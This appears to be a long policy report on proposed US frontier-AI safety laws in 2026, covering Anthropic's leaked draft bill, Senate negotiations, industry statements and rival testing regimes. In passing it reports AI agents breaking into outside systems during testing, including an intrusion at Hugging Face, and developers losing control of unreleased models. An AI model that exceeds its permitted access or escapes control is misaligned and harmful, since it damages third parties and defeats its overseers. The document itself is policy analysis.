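The other dispute was with the Commerce Department, which would have held the powers in the Senate draft. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico reported that officials had made the decision in a rapid series of phone calls with company executives, and that it worried others in the industry.

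Hashim linked this history directly to Anthropic's bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). He wrote that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, which was now focused on protecting itself. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Both were writing about the bill, not the Senate talks, but the same fear would explain an objection to a Commerce Department injunction power.

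Such a fear would also be reasonable, because a company can think the government needs a power to stop dangerous models and still not trust a particular administration to use it fairly. It is less clear that the bill would have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but Politico described a clause that barred every department, agency or officer other than Commerce from suspending a model.

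### The bill that Politico published

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16, after three anonymous sources described the company's efforts to promote it in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it "represents the proposals" of the June framework. Cimino said Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to know what the framework could look like as a bill. Mowshowitz wrote that the company was still offering the draft as a template in September. If so, Anthropic was promoting its own text while the three senators were negotiating theirs.

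According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, frontier developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

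An evaluator who found a qualifying risk in a model would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. To qualify, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list omits AI-accelerated AI development, the fourth risk in the June framework, although Hashim wrote that other parts of the bill dealt with automated AI research.

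The bill also requires public disclosure and leaves the decision to block a model to a judge, the two things Anthropic wanted from the senators, according to Punchbowl. This makes Punchbowl's account of Anthropic's objections more credible, but it does not show that those objections stopped a deal.

### The safety groups' criticism

Safety advocates compared the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act in the House. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, their two main complaints were that the bill set no standards for evaluators and that it made dangerous models too hard to block.

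Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The ban on payments tied to results would not prevent this, because a developer unhappy with a strict evaluator could hire another next time. Mowshowitz warned that the evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so a weak evaluator would also leave the Commerce Department with little evidence to show a judge.

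The department would also face a demanding standard in court. Hashim reported that it would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit bill, said the Anthropic draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove it, but the instruction to consider the harm of a block could tip a close case towards the company.

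Cimino defended the use of a court by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, where a mistake is terrible but limited, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that this had already happened with Fable 5, without a proper procedure, and thought a formal power with a quick right of appeal would be better for everyone. He accepted that officials could abuse such a power, especially by threatening to use it.

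Anthropic took the damage and casualty thresholds from California's SB 53, where they help determine which risks a developer has to plan for and report. In Anthropic's bill they would determine when the government could stop a model, and they might be much too high for that. Politico noted that no AI incident reported by mid-October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the bill, the government could act before the harm occurred, but only if the threat was imminent. In September, Amodei himself warned of a disaster six to twelve months away. Such a danger might be foreseeable for a long time but become imminent only when there was little time left to go to court.

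The critics also objected that the bill could not adapt. It did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and it overrode state laws that might have filled the gap, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that could change over time. Anthropic's bill was closer to the position of Thune, who worried that rulemaking authority would give the executive too much power, than to that of Cantwell, who wanted the department to have that authority. Anthropic and the Democrats were both sceptical of the Senate talks, but they wanted different changes.

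The preemption clause caused the most trouble. It would have overridden state laws on public disclosure of risks, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on subjects such as child safety. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order to restrict a frontier model would probably become harder than under existing law. Cimino replied that the bill preserved liability under state common law, but a lawsuit for damages usually comes after the harm.

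Even Hashim thought the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and its treatment of containment failures and automated AI research. His objection was partly about timing. The House bill dated from July, and AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, which had made stronger legislation politically possible. He thought a company that believed its own warnings should have been asking for more by October.

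### Anthropic's revisions

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction put the company "on the defensive". By October 20 Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which it called "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, and that the standard for blocking must not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

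He did not give up on preemption, because some members of Congress would not pass a law that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained. Anthropic still said it would accept a narrow override of state law in return for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz replied that the bill contained no such standard. He accepted that a company circulating a bill will ask for less than its ideal, but thought Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would now reject even if its terms were good. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language.

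Six weeks later, on November 30, Amodei made a start on that in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. The essay also revealed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

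On December 7, Anthropic's CEO answered critics who doubted that the company would support strong rules. He wrote on X that his team had drafted the October text at the request of congressional offices, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), reported that he also called the preemption clause too broad and said the document should not have looked like a finished bill. In October, a spokesperson had described the same text as a set of sensible policies that Congress should act on.

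| Subject | June framework | Bill published in October | Amodei's November and December statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | At least one qualified independent evaluator | Registered evaluators without a licence | Mandatory testing and audits, plus evaluators embedded in each company |
| Blocking a model | Government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments | A federal judge decides at Commerce's request, and only for an imminent risk | Serious safety risks can delay or block a release |
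| AI that speeds up AI development | One of the four risks covered | Not among the listed grounds for a block | Waiting periods to slow the process |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strict | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal rules mainly a minimum that states can exceed |

Amodei disputed that Anthropic had ever abandoned stricter regulation. He described its approach to California's SB 1047 and SB 53 as an effort to get the strictest rules that could pass, an approach that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised. That aim could explain a cautious bill if Congress was cautious too, but it is a weaker defence of the October text, because critics considered that text less strict than a bipartisan bill already before the House.

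He promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fitted his principles, or try to amend them. If the company still holds the last position in the table, its disagreement with the three senators has grown. Federal rules that set a minimum would let California go further, but the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on the risks it covered.

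## Other developers, investors and trade groups

The rest of the industry's position on the Senate talks is less clear. Gold reported on September 10 that frontier developers were commenting on the draft but did not name them. In public, the leaders of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) talked mostly about whether developers should slow down and who should check their models. Huamani (2026) collected many of these remarks for the Associated Press in mid-September, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. None of them mentions the Senate talks or the FRONTIER Act in the House. They give a rough idea of what each company would have liked or disliked in a federal law, but a company that dislikes a kind of law may still negotiate for better terms.

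### Google and the Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan on July 14. He wanted the United States to lead a new standards body that would test frontier models before release. He warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making AI more dangerous, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

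Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to join.

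The AI version would write benchmarks to measure what models can do in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with it up to 30 days before release, Hassabis told Axios in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the tests uncovered major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development. The reviews could later become mandatory, with rules on which models could enter the market, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

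The voluntary stage would have resembled the 30-day government review in President Trump's June order, plus a permanent specialist tester and common benchmarks. The mandatory stage would have been a much bigger change and would presumably have needed a law, because a private body has no authority of its own to keep a company's product off the market. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, which was probably realistic only for the voluntary stage.

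He thought the industry would have to fund the body so that it could hire "world-class technical talent" and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. Government testers do have trouble affording these, and OpenAI's blueprint tried to address the problem by letting CAISI offer competitive pay. But a regulator funded by the industry has a reason not to upset it. Under the FINRA model, federal supervision is supposed to correct for this, so the plan's strength would depend on the agency supervising the body.

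Hassabis's rivals were unusually complimentary about the proposal. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* quotes Altman calling it "thoughtful", Musk calling it "a good starting point" and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling it "excellent". Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the idea was growing by July 21. Hassabis also told Axios that he was getting "very positive" signals from the Trump administration.

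Despite the praise, the three laboratory heads disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios compared their plans to existing regulators. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model from its first day. Altman had proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's plan left the most to the industry, at least at the start. Semafor reported in September that sceptics feared the Senate talks would let the industry police itself. That complaint would apply even more directly to a body designed to be self-regulatory.

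Hassabis's plan could have worked alongside the Senate draft or made it less necessary. Under the draft as Reuters described it, the commerce secretary could send in government auditors, and none of the reported terms would have prevented the secretary from also relying on an industry body's test results. But senators reluctant to legislate could have cited the new body as a reason to wait. Press accounts do not make clear which outcome he preferred.

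It is also unclear how far Hassabis's proposal reflects Google's lobbying position. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the other two companies over a Massachusetts Senate proposal, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Google may have objected to a state setting the rule, to the frequency of the evaluations, or to any mandatory evaluation. Only an objection to mandatory evaluation would conflict with Hassabis's proposal, and only with its later stage.

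### The weekend of September 12

Two months later, the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to agree on something more urgent. On September 14, Gold and Wu described a "sudden appearance of alignment" among AI executives over the previous weekend and said Congress had no consensus.

The main statements came within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, followed at 7 p.m. He said the essay's direction was correct but "the details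 need working through".

These three short endorsements were of a 3,800-word essay with several quite different proposals, including embedded evaluators, common safety standards and agreements with authoritarian governments. Someone who wrote "Dario is right" could have meant any of these, or only the general worry. That afternoon, Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described the executives as calling for a global slowdown. Altman himself wrote, more mildly, that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs.

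Only the idea of embedded evaluators led to a promise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, one of the three experts who wrote about Hassabis's plan, told Huamani and Chan that such audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies made the details firm and public. Altman also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. In an interview that Fortune released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale costs a company more than posting on X, although it can have several reasons for the delay.

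Coordination between competitors also raises an antitrust problem, because a pact between rivals to develop products more slowly could violate the law. Altman said that OpenAI could act on safety without an exemption, but Amodei wanted the government's help with the antitrust issue. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was dropped in later negotiations. That effort was separate from the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune.

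The loudest objection from a competitor came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere. He argued that a few powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast the technology could advance. If AI mattered as much as they said, he wrote, its rules could not be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" with a waiver from antitrust law. His complaint was about private agreements, so it could support the case for a law, since Congress at least has to hear from companies other than the leaders.

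David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, doubted the executives' sincerity. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei argued that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, so a refusal could reflect either bad faith or the problem he described. Berkowitz raised a similar but less conspiratorial suspicion, that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

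### The June and July letters

The September statements followed two letters that had attracted more signatures and asked less of the people who signed them.

In early June, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed a letter asking Congress to regulate sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, they worried that AI was eroding the knowledge barriers that had kept most people from making biological weapons. The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026) lists Hassabis as a signatory too. Sellers would have to screen their orders and keep records that investigators could use later. Many already did some screening voluntarily, and two of them, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the letter.

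The requested law would regulate a different industry and place no duty on AI developers. Klobuchar had introduced a Senate bill to that effect in February with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. A think-tank fellow who worked on the issue called the idea "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial." That may help explain why Cruz described the later Senate draft in terms of biological and nuclear threats, since biological weapons were the one danger on which the companies and both parties already agreed. This connection is a guess, and neither senator made it.

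The July 28 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of companies building frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number soon passed 1,200. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz wrote the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

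The signatories' central worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build those tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to verify that everyone else was slowing down too, and that they did not want a pause.

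| Statement | Who took part | What they asked governments for | What they promised to do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening letter, early June | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, DNA suppliers and dozens of experts | A law making sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders and keep records | Nothing on the part of AI developers |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers | Support for international tools to pace automated AI development | Nothing |
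| Amodei's essay and the replies, September 12 | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis, each writing separately | Regulation, and help with coordination between companies and countries | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |

The commitments grew over the summer, from rules for another industry to office badges for outsiders at two of the largest developers. An executive could have signed or endorsed everything in the table and still opposed the Senate draft, because none of it settles whether developers should owe a duty of care, whether the commerce secretary should be able to block a release, or which state laws federal law should override.

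### Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered Amodei's essay on X three days later. He wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that kept its training safe, and did not need an industry-wide agreement to do so. He argued that companies could be trusted to act alone because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and because customers do not want agents that ignore their instructions. Meta had itself held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

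The argument that customers can switch to a competitor is convincing for ordinary faults, such as an agent that buys the wrong thing, but much weaker for the harm that worried Congress. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, was not OpenAI's customer in that test and could not have protected itself by switching. Liability reaches outsiders like Hugging Face, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay.

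Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, so his post does not show whether he would have accepted a federal duty of care. His position is consistent with one, because a duty of care also leaves each developer to choose its own precautions. He would probably have objected more to the blocking power. He agreed with Amodei on one point, that companies should not race to build AI that improves itself, and said Meta would put most of its computing power into serving people. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but that does not contradict Zuckerberg's position, since the letter did not call for anyone to slow down yet.

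Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, went further than Zuckerberg. "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations," he said, because market forces were already sufficient. At a conference on September 15, he said that companies should pause if they noticed that a product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

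Taken literally, Huang's remark would rule out the Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act and every other safety bill before Congress. It is the clearest statement against legislation from any of these five companies' leaders, though he made it in a debate about slowing down. Nvidia's stake also differed from the developers', because the reported duties in the Senate draft would have fallen on companies that build AI models, while Nvidia's main worry would be a slowdown that reduced demand for chips. Huang's rule also works only if the company notices the problem. In July, according to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

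Microsoft's leaders were friendlier to outside checks. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, though he did not announce any for Microsoft's laboratories. He insisted that a few companies must not control the effort and that academics and other countries should have a say. Suleyman shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely. His main criticism was that treating models as if they were people makes them riskier, and he singled out Anthropic's Claude. These remarks do not conflict with the reported Senate terms, but they are too general to count as support.

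Musk had warned about AI for years and endorsed Amodei's essay, but he did not trust officials to decide which models were safe. He told The Economist that summer that someone in government without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to know whether to allow a release. He wanted competitors to get a week or two with each new model before its release, because they would know where to look for problems and have an incentive to report them. They would also have an incentive to exaggerate the problems and to study a rival's unreleased product, so the scheme would need a referee. A government power to block releases could meet that need, with competitors supplying evidence and an official or judge making the decision. But Musk's objection to government judgement suggests that he would not have liked letting the commerce secretary decide.

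### Open-weight models

Some of these companies had a further reason to worry about a safety law, because they publish open-weight models or profit when others do. The trained parameters of these models are public, so anyone with the right hardware can run or change the models. On July 24 Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. He argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Four days later Zuckerberg argued that wide access to powerful AI protects against its control by a handful of companies and governments.

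Once a model's weights are public, no company can monitor, restrict or recall it, according to Axios. This is a problem for lawmakers because several duties in the bills and proposals of 2026 depend on developers being able to do those things.

| Duty | If only the developer runs the model | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Possible | Possible, but users may later change what the testers examined |
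| Obeying an order not to release | Possible | Possible, as long as the order comes before publication |
| Withdrawing a released model | The developer switches off access | Existing copies keep running |
| Monitoring how people use it | The developer can check its own records | The developer sees only the use on its own servers |
| Reporting incidents | The developer can discover many of them itself | The developer often depends on others to tell it |
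| Repairing a weakness | One update can reach every customer | Users can keep the old version |

Anthropic could not have switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody in June if it had published their weights. For the same reason, the emergency suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act would be less effective against open-weight models, as would any order under the "ongoing injunction power" that Anthropic reportedly objected to in the Senate talks. A government has to act before a dangerous open-weight model is released to stop it, so testing before release is more important for open-weight models than for closed ones.

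The duty of care raises a subtler problem, because developers can foresee that someone will strip the safeguards out of a published model. Under a strict reading, they would have to answer for every altered copy, which could make it legally unsafe to publish any very capable model. Under a more moderate reading, they would have to test the model with its safeguards removed and publish it only if it stayed below some level of danger. None of the terms that Reuters reported treats open-weight models separately, so it is unclear which reading the senators had in mind, or whether they had discussed the question.

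Open-weight developers' best argument against strict rules concerned China. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed close to the frontier. An American law could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a comparable model, but people could still download Kimi K3. American defenders would then have to rely on foreign models or on closed models they could get permission to use.

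Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same release. On July 27 he called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, a technique in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. He wanted to make it harder for China to build such models, but he did not support a blanket ban on open weights. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether dangerous capabilities or concentrated control was the bigger threat. New evidence could change people's minds on that question, such as a serious attack with an open-weight model or a defence that only open weights made possible.

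OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter while selling closed models and supporting outside tests of frontier systems, so the letter did not simply represent opposition to regulation. OpenAI had also endorsed the pacing letter within the same week. A company could reasonably want open models for most purposes and strict limits on the most advanced ones, and a law with a high enough threshold would allow both. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, for instance, would have exempted a small developer of open models but not Meta.

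### Trade groups, investors and election spending

Smaller companies mostly reach Congress through trade associations. In early June, Caleb Max, head of one such group, the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Semafor that with every passing day he thought a federal law was "probably not going to happen". His best hope was that Congress would produce a framework and that Trump would endorse it and stand up to opponents of the industry such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who wanted stricter rules.

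Max was talking about federal legislation in general, not the Senate talks. The closest thing to a bill at the time was the House draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. He described the obstacle as political and said little about which duties his members could accept. His remarks also don't show what the larger associations that represent technology companies, such as TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA, ITI, BSA or the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted from the three senators.

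Another person familiar with the industry's thinking said companies were "growing impatient" because states were getting ahead of any federal preemption and Trump's June order had not achieved what many companies hoped for. According to Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, some lobbyists had apparently concluded by August that preemption was a losing issue with voters. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety laws and wanted Congress to set preemption aside, so his account of lobbyists' private views deserves some caution.

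Investors were also divided. Axios reported that many of them broadly agreed with Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on independent testing and national rules, while Sacks voiced the suspicion on the other side. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz have an obvious interest in which companies a law covers, because they invest in companies that hope to overtake the leaders, and certification is easier for a company that already has lawyers, security staff and government contacts. That interest doesn't establish their position on the Senate draft. Investors in the leaders have different concerns. Huamani and Chan noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards potentially record share sales, and a safety law could either slow their growth or reassure buyers.

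By April, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all spending money to influence AI rules, according to *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026). Because the three companies disagreed about a great deal, their spending was not a single industry campaign. It also began at least five months before Gold reported on the Senate draft, so it is poor evidence of what any of them thought of that text.

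The money affected the talks less directly. In early October, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Companies that expected Democrats to be stricter in January had a reason to accept a moderate deal in the autumn, while those that expected to influence the new members, or preferred no law, had a reason to wait. Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they might be able to claim more of the credit for a bill after the election.

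## Who tests the models and who can block a release

Nearly everyone who proposed a federal AI law in 2026 wanted someone outside the developer to examine frontier models. They disagreed about who should do it, whether a developer could refuse, and what would happen if an examiner found something dangerous. By December, members of Congress had written several rival bills with different answers to these questions.

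### The self-policing objection

Gold reported the concerns about the talks that Cantwell had posted on September 9. Cantwell again called for testing by the national laboratories. At a hearing on June 30, she had said she wanted the government to lead the testing with its own experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

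Ramzanali, a witness that day, said the scale of the problem was "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime", according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript (2026). Cantwell replied that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". She was probably thinking of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the government's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

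The objection is that a duty of care leaves too much to the company. Under the terms Reuters reported, a developer would choose its own tests, run them, interpret the results and decide which precautions were reasonable. The commerce secretary could ask for proof, but would need a reason, and the company would hold most of the information that could provide one. Courts also tend to judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do. With only about five frontier developers, all racing each other, their shared habits could become the legal standard.

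The company would also make these judgements when a bad result would hurt it most, with a launch date set and a competitor close behind. Even an honest team can adjust and re-run a worrying test until the result improves, and each adjustment can look justified at the time.

Twenty organisations signed the September 16 letter to Senate leaders that ARI published. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as two groups that don't specialise in AI, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. They wanted mandatory, independent audits. In a separate set of conditions for a federal law, ARI wrote that "no arrangement of private assurers" could replace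 government authority, which would also rule out relying on private auditors alone.

Some Democrats compared AI with social media. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote on September 13 that Congress had already seen what happens when inaction leaves technology companies "to regulate themselves". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors inside the company, an idea Amodei had published the day before.

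The phrase "police itself" is somewhat unfair to the Senate draft that Rozen's sources described, which reportedly included government auditors and the power to block releases. The phrase better fits the bill that Thune described later in September, which would let companies opt into testing. The more accurate complaint about the reported draft is that a model would go on sale unless an official became suspicious, asked the right question and acted in time.

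Cantwell published her alternative on October 7, after the senators had already reached their standstill. Its six principles included mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. The part that mattered most for the talks was the federal role in testing, which Roll Call put in its headline, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

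### The case for a duty of care

A duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm covers a new danger as soon as a developer could have seen it coming. If Congress had instead written a list of required tests in the spring of 2026, the list would probably have covered help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it might well have missed large groups of agents coordinating an attack on a company without being asked to. Under a duty of care, passing a required test also would not prove that a company had been careful enough.

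But an agency that writes rules can adapt too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would make a Commerce Department official review the requirements for developers' safety plans at least once a year and update them as needed. Thune objected that rulemaking would give the executive too much power, but that does not show that a duty of care would keep up with the technology any better. With a duty of care, it may also take a lawsuit to find out what the law requires, and the suit may come after the harm.

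The shortage of government testers is a stronger argument. CAISI's budget was $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* called too little to assess models reliably and systematically. If Congress required testing before the government had enough testers, new models would either be delayed or, as OpenAI's blueprint accepted, be released with little testing.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, nevertheless used the same budget figure to argue for mandatory vetting and for barring the public release of any model that failed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also thought the shortage was a reason to start early, because the government cannot build this expertise in days or even months. He was writing about the FRONTIER Act's forerunner, a House discussion draft that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Third Way and Bullock seem right. The shortage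 justifies delaying the start of compulsory testing, but Congress has less reason to fund testers if it never requires the tests.

Licensed private testers, an idea promoted by the organisation Fathom, are a possible way round the shortage. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom writer, argued that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". It called for private bodies to give models something like a crash test, and for CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts, to decide how much risk was acceptable. This answers the claim that only a government laboratory can do the testing, without leaving the tests to developers.

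Congress could also have combined the two approaches by making tests compulsory for frontier developers and giving them a duty to take care over whatever the tests missed. Doctors, similarly, need a licence and can still be sued for negligence.

### The rival bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later revised it. By December Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

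A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the board 45 days' access to a model before its release. Cruz blocked the bill on September 29, the day he confirmed that his own talks had produced no agreement.

Two more bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft around the start of December. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

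The table compares these designs with the Senate draft and the two companies' proposals. The FRONTIER row uses the July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The last two rows are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and Jacobs' press release.

| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | What is published | Who can block | What a court must find |
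|---|---|---|---|---|---|
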